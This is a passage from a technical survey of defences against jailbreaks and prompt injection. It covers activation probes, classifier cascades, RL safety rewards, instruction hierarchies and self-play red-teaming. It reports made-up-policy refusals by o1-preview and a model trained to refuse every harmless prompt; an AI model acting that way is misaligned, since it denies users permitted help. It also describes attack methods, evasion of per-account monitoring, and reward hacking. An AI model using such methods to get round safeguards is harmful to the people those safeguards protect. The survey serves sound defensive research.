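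p_t = σ(z̄_t), where z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Each z is a linear score like the one in the Gemini probes, but computed from the joined activations of all layers. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm. In use, the service instead keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The labels again apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange usually starts harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to raise its score on harmless openings. The loss at each token therefore has the weight

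w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 1, a position scoring 3 has a weight of 0.993 and one scoring −2 has a weight of 0.007, if they are the only two. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring token gets the most weight, so training concentrates on the likeliest false alarm.

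On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two did better than either alone. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, it passes suspicious exchanges to the text classifier and the service combines their scores:

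z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The table compares the four systems Anthropic's team tested. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computation | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
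| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0.

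The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Some of the refused messages may have been real attacks. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample for a different set of rules. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

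Robustness probably improved too, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The team also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final system. A universal jailbreak here is a single attack that obtains answers to all eight target questions that score at least half as high as an unguarded model's. All eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

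This standard is hard for an attacker to meet. Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions in a subject. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions and might meet that definition.

Whether a jailbreak is found also depends on who is testing. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade and drew out answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic was still reporting no universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, a later model. The company described one jailbreak, which had prompted a response from the US government, as potentially "narrow,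 non-universal".

### Other cascades and newer probes

A cascade can also save computation on clear cases of harm. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their Gemini probe. The service accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt, though the margins of error were wide.

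*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a small memory from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a long session. The researchers divided sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label over a million of them. Labelling passages trains the probe to locate harm within a session, so a service can let a safe reply through even after a harmful request.

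Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The two were much closer on whole sessions, where the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. Its main advantages are therefore that it is better at locating harm within a session and adds little overhead. With one extra graphics processor, it slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

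Performance again depended on the source of the data. With stricter thresholds, which allowed flags on 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 92.1% of the team's synthetic harmful sessions. It detected 72.7% of those from real use, even though such sessions made up more than half of the training set. Even with the looser thresholds, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

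Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had found against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one unflagged attack. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attack aimed at it. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. But attackers have evaded detectors that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

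### Training a detector adversarially

The embedding attacks used in continuous adversarial training can also be used to train a detector. *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the detector into the chat model, which adds one extra token, "safe" or "harm", after each answer. If the token is "harm", the service replaces the answer with a refusal. The extra token takes little time because the model has already processed the conversation. On ordinary prompts, the average delay rose from 1.73 to 1.75 seconds.

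For 1,000 ordinary instructions, the training target is the model's usual answer followed by "safe". For 100 harmful requests, the method first searches for a perturbation δ that achieves

max over δ of log p(ŷ, "safe" | E(x) + δ)

This attack adds "safe" to the target of the earlier embedding attack, so it tries to obtain a harmful answer ŷ and fool the detector at the same time. A judge checks what the model actually writes under this attack, and training teaches the model to add "harm" if the attack worked and "safe" if it didn't. The defence gave no protection when trained without the attacks, and the model rejected every ordinary test prompt when trained without the ordinary instructions.

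Wang and colleagues tested STShield on two models from 2023, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, using 50 harmful requests. AmpleGCG, which uses a trained model to produce GCG-like strings, succeeded on every request against both undefended models. STShield cut its success rate to 30% on Vicuna and 12% on Llama 2. It reduced TAP's success rate on Vicuna only from 28% to 22%, and one attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 6% to 10%.

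These figures have a serious weakness, because the same rule labelled the detector's training examples and judged its test results. Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack in both cases. Scores on MT-Bench also fell slightly, from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna. Because the safety token comes last, a service must either hold back the whole answer until the check is complete or let the user read it before it has been checked.

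### Updating a filter after an attack

All these detectors may miss an attack the first time it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a developer can repair a filter after seeing only a few examples of an attack. A language model is given a successful jailbreak and asked to summarise its strategy and imitate it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer then fine-tunes the input filter on the imitations and on ordinary prompts, and adjusts the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

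The tests covered six jailbreak strategies on three models, all since superseded. Training the filter on one example of each strategy and its imitations cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kind, and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as one with a different cipher. When the filter trained only on the original examples, attacks in the two groups combined still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the imitations were included. A simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on altered ones.

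The altered attacks were variants of ones the developer had already seen, so the experiment measures how well a fix carries over to similar attacks, not how the filter handles a completely new strategy. The method also requires the developer to notice that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful answers after the service has sent them. They point out that this is a poor safeguard where one harmful answer could do great damage, but a better one where an attacker needs many answers over a long period.

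### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

Counting flags per user helps with classifiers as it does with anomaly detectors, and Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. This can work even if the classifiers miss most of a user's attacks. If a service flags 5% of an attacker's prompts and 0.05% of an ordinary user's, then after 200 prompts the attacker will have ten flags on average and the ordinary user will have 0.1.

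An attacker can hide this pattern by using more accounts. If the same 200 prompts come from 100 accounts, each account sends two and receives 0.1 flags on average, just like the ordinary user. The service then has to compare traffic across accounts, for example by looking for many slightly different versions of one prompt. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed an automated attack that defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It concluded that defences which examine one interaction at a time would struggle to stop such attacks, and it recommends monitoring traffic in batches for suspicious patterns.

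This kind of monitoring works best while an attacker is still experimenting on the service. Someone who finishes developing a jailbreak on an open model may then need only a few messages on the service, which leaves little for a monitor to detect.

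## Reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers

Monitoring helps little against an attacker who already has a working jailbreak and sends only a few messages, so defense still depends heavily on the chat model refusing harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches refusal by having the model imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer scores them, so nobody has to write the ideal answer in advance.

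### The objective

The model in training is the policy, π, which gives every possible answer y to a prompt x a probability. In every round, the model writes several answers, a reward function R(x, y) scores them, and an update shifts the weights towards the higher-scoring ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, use the standard objective, which is to maximise

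E[ R(x, y) − β D(π ‖ π₀) ]

where E is the average over prompts and answers, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers that the new model writes. It grows as the model drifts from the original, and β sets how much that drift costs. Without this penalty, a model can more easily drift into strange answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking.

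For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β). Suppose the homework helper may not give out finished solutions, and its original model refuses a request for them 50% of the time and a harmless request to explain fractions 10% of the time. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for any refusal and 0 for any other answer, with β = 0.5, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, on both prompts. The model then refuses the forbidden request 88% of the time, but it also refuses the harmless one 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, it refuses both more than 99.9% of the time.

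Leaving the harmless prompt out of training wouldn't solve this, for the same reason that R2D2 needed ordinary conversations in its training. A two-sided reward gives 1 for refusing the forbidden request and 1 for answering the harmless one. With β = 0.5, the model still refuses the forbidden request 88% of the time, and it refuses the harmless one 1.5% of the time, down from 10%.

### Human preferences and written rules

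When the reward comes from human preferences, a gap in the rankings can have the same effect as a one-sided reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI that got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The annotators were told to rank a varied set of answers, but not how often to include a bad refusal of a harmless prompt. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, although safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The team added a low-ranked refusal to every harmless prompt and trained again.

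Annotators also bring their own assumptions. In one experiment, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new rankings.

Mu and colleagues replaced the safety rankings with written rules. They broke the policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as that it refuses, contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true. The reward is

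R(x, y) = R₀(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

where R₀ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and the weights wᵢ determine how much each statement counts. For a forbidden request, the rules rank a brief, polite refusal above a preachy one, and a preachy one above an answer with forbidden content. For a harmless request, they rank a helpful answer above a refusal.

The weights come from minimising max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)) over pairs of ranked answers, which pushes the better answer's reward at least 1 above the worse answer's. For example, if R₀ gives a forbidden answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, the rules have to favour the refusal by 2.5 to reach that margin. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 answers, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

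The table compares three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Researchers judged the answers for the first two columns, and an automated grader judged those for the last.

| Safety reward | Answers with forbidden content | Harmless prompts refused | Forbidden content on unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human rankings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

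The rules avoided most of the false refusals that human rankings caused, but they let through some forbidden content. Nobody optimised the test prompts against the trained models, so the results measure how well the models judge requests more than how well they resist a determined attacker. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and weaker graders led to more false refusals.

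### Reasoning over a safety policy

A model trained on rankings or rule-based scores is never shown the policy behind them and has to infer it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy's text directly to a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, puts the relevant part of the policy into its system prompt, and has it reason about the policy and answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the results, which teaches it to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model that can read the policy.

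OpenAI used deliberative alignment for o1, a 2024 model it has since replaced. In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) reports that unsafe answers on a difficult set of requests fell from 28.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 7.6% to 6%. On prompts that combined text and images, false refusals fell from 52% to 4%, but unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

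Reasoning about rules can also go wrong when the model recalls the rules incorrectly. An automated monitor checked about 100,000 answers from o1-preview, an earlier version, and flagged 91 in which the model withheld information because of a policy it had made up. In one example from OpenAI, the model refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would help the user cheat.

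In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models without this training, and he expects attackers to develop new ones that target the chain of thought. Some older attacks already worked. When Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models, the attacks succeeded least often against o1-mini, in an average of 16.8% of attempts. But ReNeLLM, a 2023 attack that hides a harmful request inside another task such as completing code, succeeded against o1-mini in 68.5% of attempts.

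Reinforcement learning may damage a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a reasoning model scored 49.2% on difficult science questions before safety training, 47.5% after supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning, and 49.7% after reinforcement learning. These differences are small.

### Ranking instructions by authority

A safety policy is little help against a prompt injection that asks for something the policy allows, like approving a job candidate. The model must also prioritize instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system prompt first, then the user, then text from tools, such as web pages. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user.

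Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy by working down the ranks:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of answers that follow the instructions at rank i, and Bᵢ is the set of answers still acceptable after considering that rank. Suppose the system prompt requires an answer in the data format JSON, the user asks for a list of rivers, and a web page contains an instruction to write a poem without any JSON. The user's request is compatible with the system prompt, so the acceptable answers are lists of rivers in JSON. None of these follows the web page's instruction, so the model should ignore it.

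OpenAI trained o1 on examples of conflicting messages. In one test, the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and not to reveal the solution to a user who tried to trick it. OpenAI reports that o1 succeeded in 95% of cases and GPT-4o in 33%. In another test, the system prompt banned a certain phrase and a developer message was designed to make the model write it. Here o1 did worse, succeeding in 70% of cases compared with GPT-4o's 82%.

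*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about how its instructions relate before following any of them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt and left the other half compatible, so the model can't earn a high reward by always ignoring the user.

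Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on much simpler tasks, such as answering only in JSON or never revealing a PIN. During training, another model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and a short program then checks the answer. The team left out jailbreaks because no simple program can grade them, and a model in training can learn to exploit a language-model judge's mistakes. In one group of tasks, the requests look forbidden but are harmless, and refusing them counts as a failure.

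| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instruction obeyed, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Higher-ranked instruction obeyed, against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe answers, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless password requests answered correctly (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to o1's | 71% | 66% |

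Unsafe answers dropped even though the training included no jailbreaks. A model that reliably obeys its system prompt also obeys a safety policy written there. But people who adapted their attacks still got through 11.8% of the time, and ordinary chat answers became slightly worse. The model also scored almost perfectly on prompt injections against agents, though only in a static test.

Agents may receive text from many sources that don't fit into four ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a numerical privilege to any stretch of text, even to parts of the same message. If two instructions with the same privilege conflict, the later one wins. This relies on the model following the privilege tags, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style often matters more than the tag. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes an earlier approach that builds the rank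 into the embeddings instead, and it extends hierarchy training to instructions in images.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons about rules before answering might apply them better with more time to think. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini by letting them reason for longer, without training them on the attacks or telling them what to expect.

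In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker, who tried to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus 1, or with seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word. The team also varied the attacker's effort, for example by allowing longer prompts or more attempts. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. In some, it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

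Longer reasoning did not reliably help with requests for forbidden information. An automated attacker often found wordings that made it unclear whether answering would break the rules, and its success rate did not fall when the model reasoned for longer. Even human evaluators struggled to agree on these cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more carefully with more time but can't make a vague law precise. They also developed an attack that makes the model reason less, and suggested that another could trap it in unproductive reasoning.

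The benefit also depends on whether the attacker can see the model's reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models such as Qwen3 more robust. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer chain of thought has more places where forbidden material can appear, even if the model refuses in its final answer.

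According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and it helps more when the model is already robust. If so, extra reasoning works best with adversarial training and can't replace it.

### Training a separate model to rewrite prompts

A company that can't retrain its chat model can instead train a small model to rewrite each prompt before the chat model reads it. Rewording may break an attack that depends on exact wording, or make a disguised request easier to recognise. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned a rewriter with 2 billion parameters on pairs of original and improved prompts. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

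R = λ R_q + (1 − λ) R_s

where R_q scores the quality of the chat model's answer, R_s is a safety classifier's score for it, and λ sets the balance between them. The table shows the share of successful attempts against two 2023 models. The attacker had developed GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN prompts against the chat model without the rewriter, and ReNeLLM was absent from the rewriter's training.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | With rewriter | Llama 2 7B | With rewriter |
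|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 82% | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| AutoDAN | 80% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ReNeLLM | 60% | 52% | 44% | 8% |

The rewriter also improved ordinary answers, according to a reward model that the team hadn't used in training. PAIR's success on Llama 2 rose by only four of 50 requests, but this shows that a clearer prompt can help the attacker too. Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the improvement. On Vicuna, a rewriter without it did better against GCG and AutoDAN, which succeeded in 24% and 22% of attempts. On Llama 2, however, ReNeLLM succeeded in 38% of attempts against the rewriter without reinforcement learning and 8% against the one with it.

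A fixed rewriter gives an attacker time to find a way around it. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, keep training theirs while the service is running. They begin with a two-sided reward. On a harmless prompt it is

R = S(y, a) − max( (S(y, r) − S(a, r)) / (1 − S(a, r)), 0 )

where S measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, y is the chat model's answer, a is a good answer and r is a refusal. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a and r have a similarity of 0.2. If the model gives the good answer, the reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If it refuses, the reward is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. On a jailbreak, a and r largely swap places, so that refusal scores highest.

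Once the service is running, the system assumes that any prompt the chat model refuses is harmful, and trains the rewriter to make the model more likely to refuse similar prompts. This targets attackers who keep adjusting a rejected prompt. Because their prompts are alike, the updates could all push the rewriter in one direction, so Kaneko and colleagues take the part of each update that lies along the direction of earlier ones and shrink it to 1% of its size. If earlier updates pointed along (1, 0) and the new one is (3, 4), the system applies (0.03, 4). They also mix in old harmful and harmless examples to preserve what the rewriter learned earlier.

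On Llama 3 70B, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 61% with the fixed rewriter and 31% with continued training. Results for the other four attacks were similar, with success rates of 30% to 36% under continued training. The team left each attack out of the earlier training when testing against it. The rewriter also made good answers to harmless questions slightly more likely, but that does not measure false refusals. False refusals could build up, since a wrongly refused prompt becomes a training example for more refusals, and an attacker might cause this deliberately.

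### What the reward doesn't reach

Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers to the prompts in its training set, but the improvement may not carry over to other prompts. Xu and colleagues note that most safety training data consist of short exchanges with a single question. This may help explain why ActorBreaker, which approaches a forbidden request gradually over several turns, succeeded in 53% of attempts against o1-mini and 61% on average across the ten models.

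Training on instruction conflicts has had a similar gap. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) distinguishes between goals (what to do) and constraints (how to do it). For example, a system prompt to translate and a user's request for a summary are conflicting goals. The team found no conflicts between goals in the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Adding them made models follow the instruction hierarchy better, and training on them alone helped on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. These gains suggest that the existing sets had left models with a weakness, which the team found only by classifying conflicts systematically.

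Refusals can also be shallow, meaning they depend mostly on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens. Even a base model usually refuses if its answer starts with an apology. If an attacker gets the model past the opening, the rest of the answer may be almost as harmful as it would be without safety training. Reinforcement learning can leave this gap because a model that always refuses in its first words rarely produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to learn to recover from them.

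Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. On Llama 2 7B, prefilling attacks succeeded on roughly half of requests before this training and on fewer than one in twenty afterwards. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. They also proposed a fine-tuning objective that limits how far the model's predictions for the first few tokens can change. This can protect refusals when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service. It doesn't stop someone who has the weights, because they can fine-tune without the limit.

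Newer models vary widely in how well they resist attack. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that relies on getting the model to begin its answer with particular words. It succeeded in 95% of attempts against Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, and 99% against DeepSeek-V3, but in 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none against o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

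## Training attacker and defender against each other

People can't write attacks fast enough to cover every gap in a model's training, so developers can train a second model, the attacker, to write them. In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time, so the attacks keep changing as the defender learns to resist them.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attacker of this kind, trained at DeepMind against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier estimated the probability r that the chatbot's reply to the attacker's question was offensive, and the attacker's reward was −log(1 − r). A reply with r = 0.5 gave a reward of 0.69, and one with r = 0.99 gave 4.6. As in the usual objective for reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the attacker close to its starting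 point.

Before this training, 3.7% of half a million generated questions drew an offensive reply. With the weakest penalty, the trained attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often succeeded, so training reinforced that question. Training the chatbot on those questions would have fixed only one narrow weakness. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as likely to succeed as those written by paid human testers.

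The reward causes this repetition, according to Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Once the attacker has a prompt that works, repeating it pays as well as finding another. They therefore trained the attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − β D(π ‖ π₀) − λ log π(x) + Σ λᵢ Bᵢ(x)

where x is the attack, y is the target's answer and R(y) measures how harmful the answer is. The term with log π(x) rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. Each Bᵢ is a novelty reward, which falls when x shares phrases or meaning with attacks the model has already written. For example, suppose one attack earns 0.9 and another 0.7. An attacker rewarded only for harm will settle on the first, but if repetition costs it 0.4 in novelty, the second becomes the better choice.

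The attacker with novelty rewards made GPT-2 produce toxic text about as often as an attacker without them, and its prompts were much more varied. It also succeeded more often than the other attacker against models trained to follow instructions. All of these target models are now very old. Rewarding variety in the target's answers instead of in the attacks did not make the attacks more varied.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first generated a varied set of goals and then trained an attacker to achieve them, so variety no longer depended entirely on the attacker. Limited variety is still a problem, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how an attacker's methods are distributed as well as how often they succeed.

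### Two attacks and two patches

Training against an attacker that knows several tricks may still not produce lasting progress. Suppose there are only two attacks, role-play and encoding, and the defender can keep only one patch at a time. The table shows how often each attack succeeds.

| Attack | Role-play patch | Encoding patch |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0% | 100% |
| Encoding | 100% | 0% |

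If the defender starts with the role-play patch, the attacker switches to encoding and always succeeds. The developer then trains the defender on encoding attacks, which overwrites the role-play patch. The attacker goes back to role-play, the developer patches that, and both sides are back where they started. Each patch cuts the success rate of the latest attack from 100% to 0%, so a developer who tests only that attack sees a large improvement every time.

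This game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. At equilibrium, each side picks one of its two options at random with equal probability, and half the attacks succeed. Players who take turns making their best reply never reach this equilibrium. Players who both update at once, in small steps, may not reach it either, because their strategies can keep circling it.

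The cycle depends on the defender forgetting its earlier patch. A real model can usually learn more than one patch, and a defender with both would stop every attack in this game. Developers can help the defender keep both by mixing old attacks into each round of training, as Howe and colleagues did with their pool. They can also train the attacker against several defenders with different patches, so that no single trick beats them all.

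### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a method first published in 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a game with these steps:

1. The model, as attacker, receives a plain "seed" prompt, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It reasons in private and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim, and a harmless one should become a prompt that looks suspicious but is still harmless.
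3. The same model, as defender, sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private, then answers.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Training adjusts the shared weights using the rewards for both roles.

Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Half of each kind go to the defender without rewriting, so it also trains on plain requests.

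The defender gains an amount h if its answer is harmless and loses h if the answer is harmful. It gains a further amount q for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses q for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of each, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. With h = q = 1, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
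|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Both roles earn a small extra reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their public text. The attacker also earns a reward if its rewritten prompt matches the seed in being harmful or harmless. Without this reward, it could drop the original request and pursue whatever was easiest. Liu and colleagues also mix in fine-tuning on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts, because the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

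### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. The attacker's strategy π_A chooses a prompt x, the defender's strategy π_D chooses an answer y, and a judge gives the answer a score r(x, y). The attacker tries to make the average score low and the defender tries to make it high:

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(x, y) ]

An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0. By the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium, so it is safe.

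The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀. An attacker could send x₀ every time and keep the defender's average score at −1. The attacker at equilibrium does as well as it can, so the defender's average score at equilibrium must also be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by changing its strategy, so this can't be an equilibrium.

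The argument holds only if refusal never scores below zero. In training, refusing a harmless prompt earns h − q, while giving a harmful answer to a prompt the judge considers harmless earns q − h. Refusal is therefore the better choice only if h is larger than q. If they are equal, both choices earn 0. The rewards for format and faithful rewriting also lie outside the zero-sum game, and Liu and colleagues treat them as approximate limits on the strategies each side may use.

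A defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. Any usefulness has to come from the rewards for answering harmless prompts.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but chat models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a defender gives an unsafe answer to x₀ a quarter of the time and a perfect one otherwise. Its average score on x₀ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so an attacker gains nothing by sending x₀ every time, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. For such a model, the argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

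"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. To check whether the defender had merely overfit to their judge, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge and scored it with the usual one. It still gave far fewer harmful answers than the undefended model, which makes simple overfitting to one judge unlikely, though two judges can make the same mistakes.

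The theorem also does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their attacker rewrites one seed into a single message, which leaves out long conversations and many other attacks. The trained models still give harmful answers at substantial rates, so in practice training fell well short of the theorem's guarantee.

### How much self-play adds

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. Their 14 benchmarks were 11 static tests and three automated attacks that adjust to the model under test.

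Self-play reportedly cut attack success by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. The 95% figure comes from plain harmful requests, which succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B 6.3% of the time before training and 0.3% after. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts, also lowered the rate to 0.3%.

The two methods differ more on disguised requests. The table compares them with the undefended models. Both trained versions include the extra fine-tuning on ordinary answers. The first four rows give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded.

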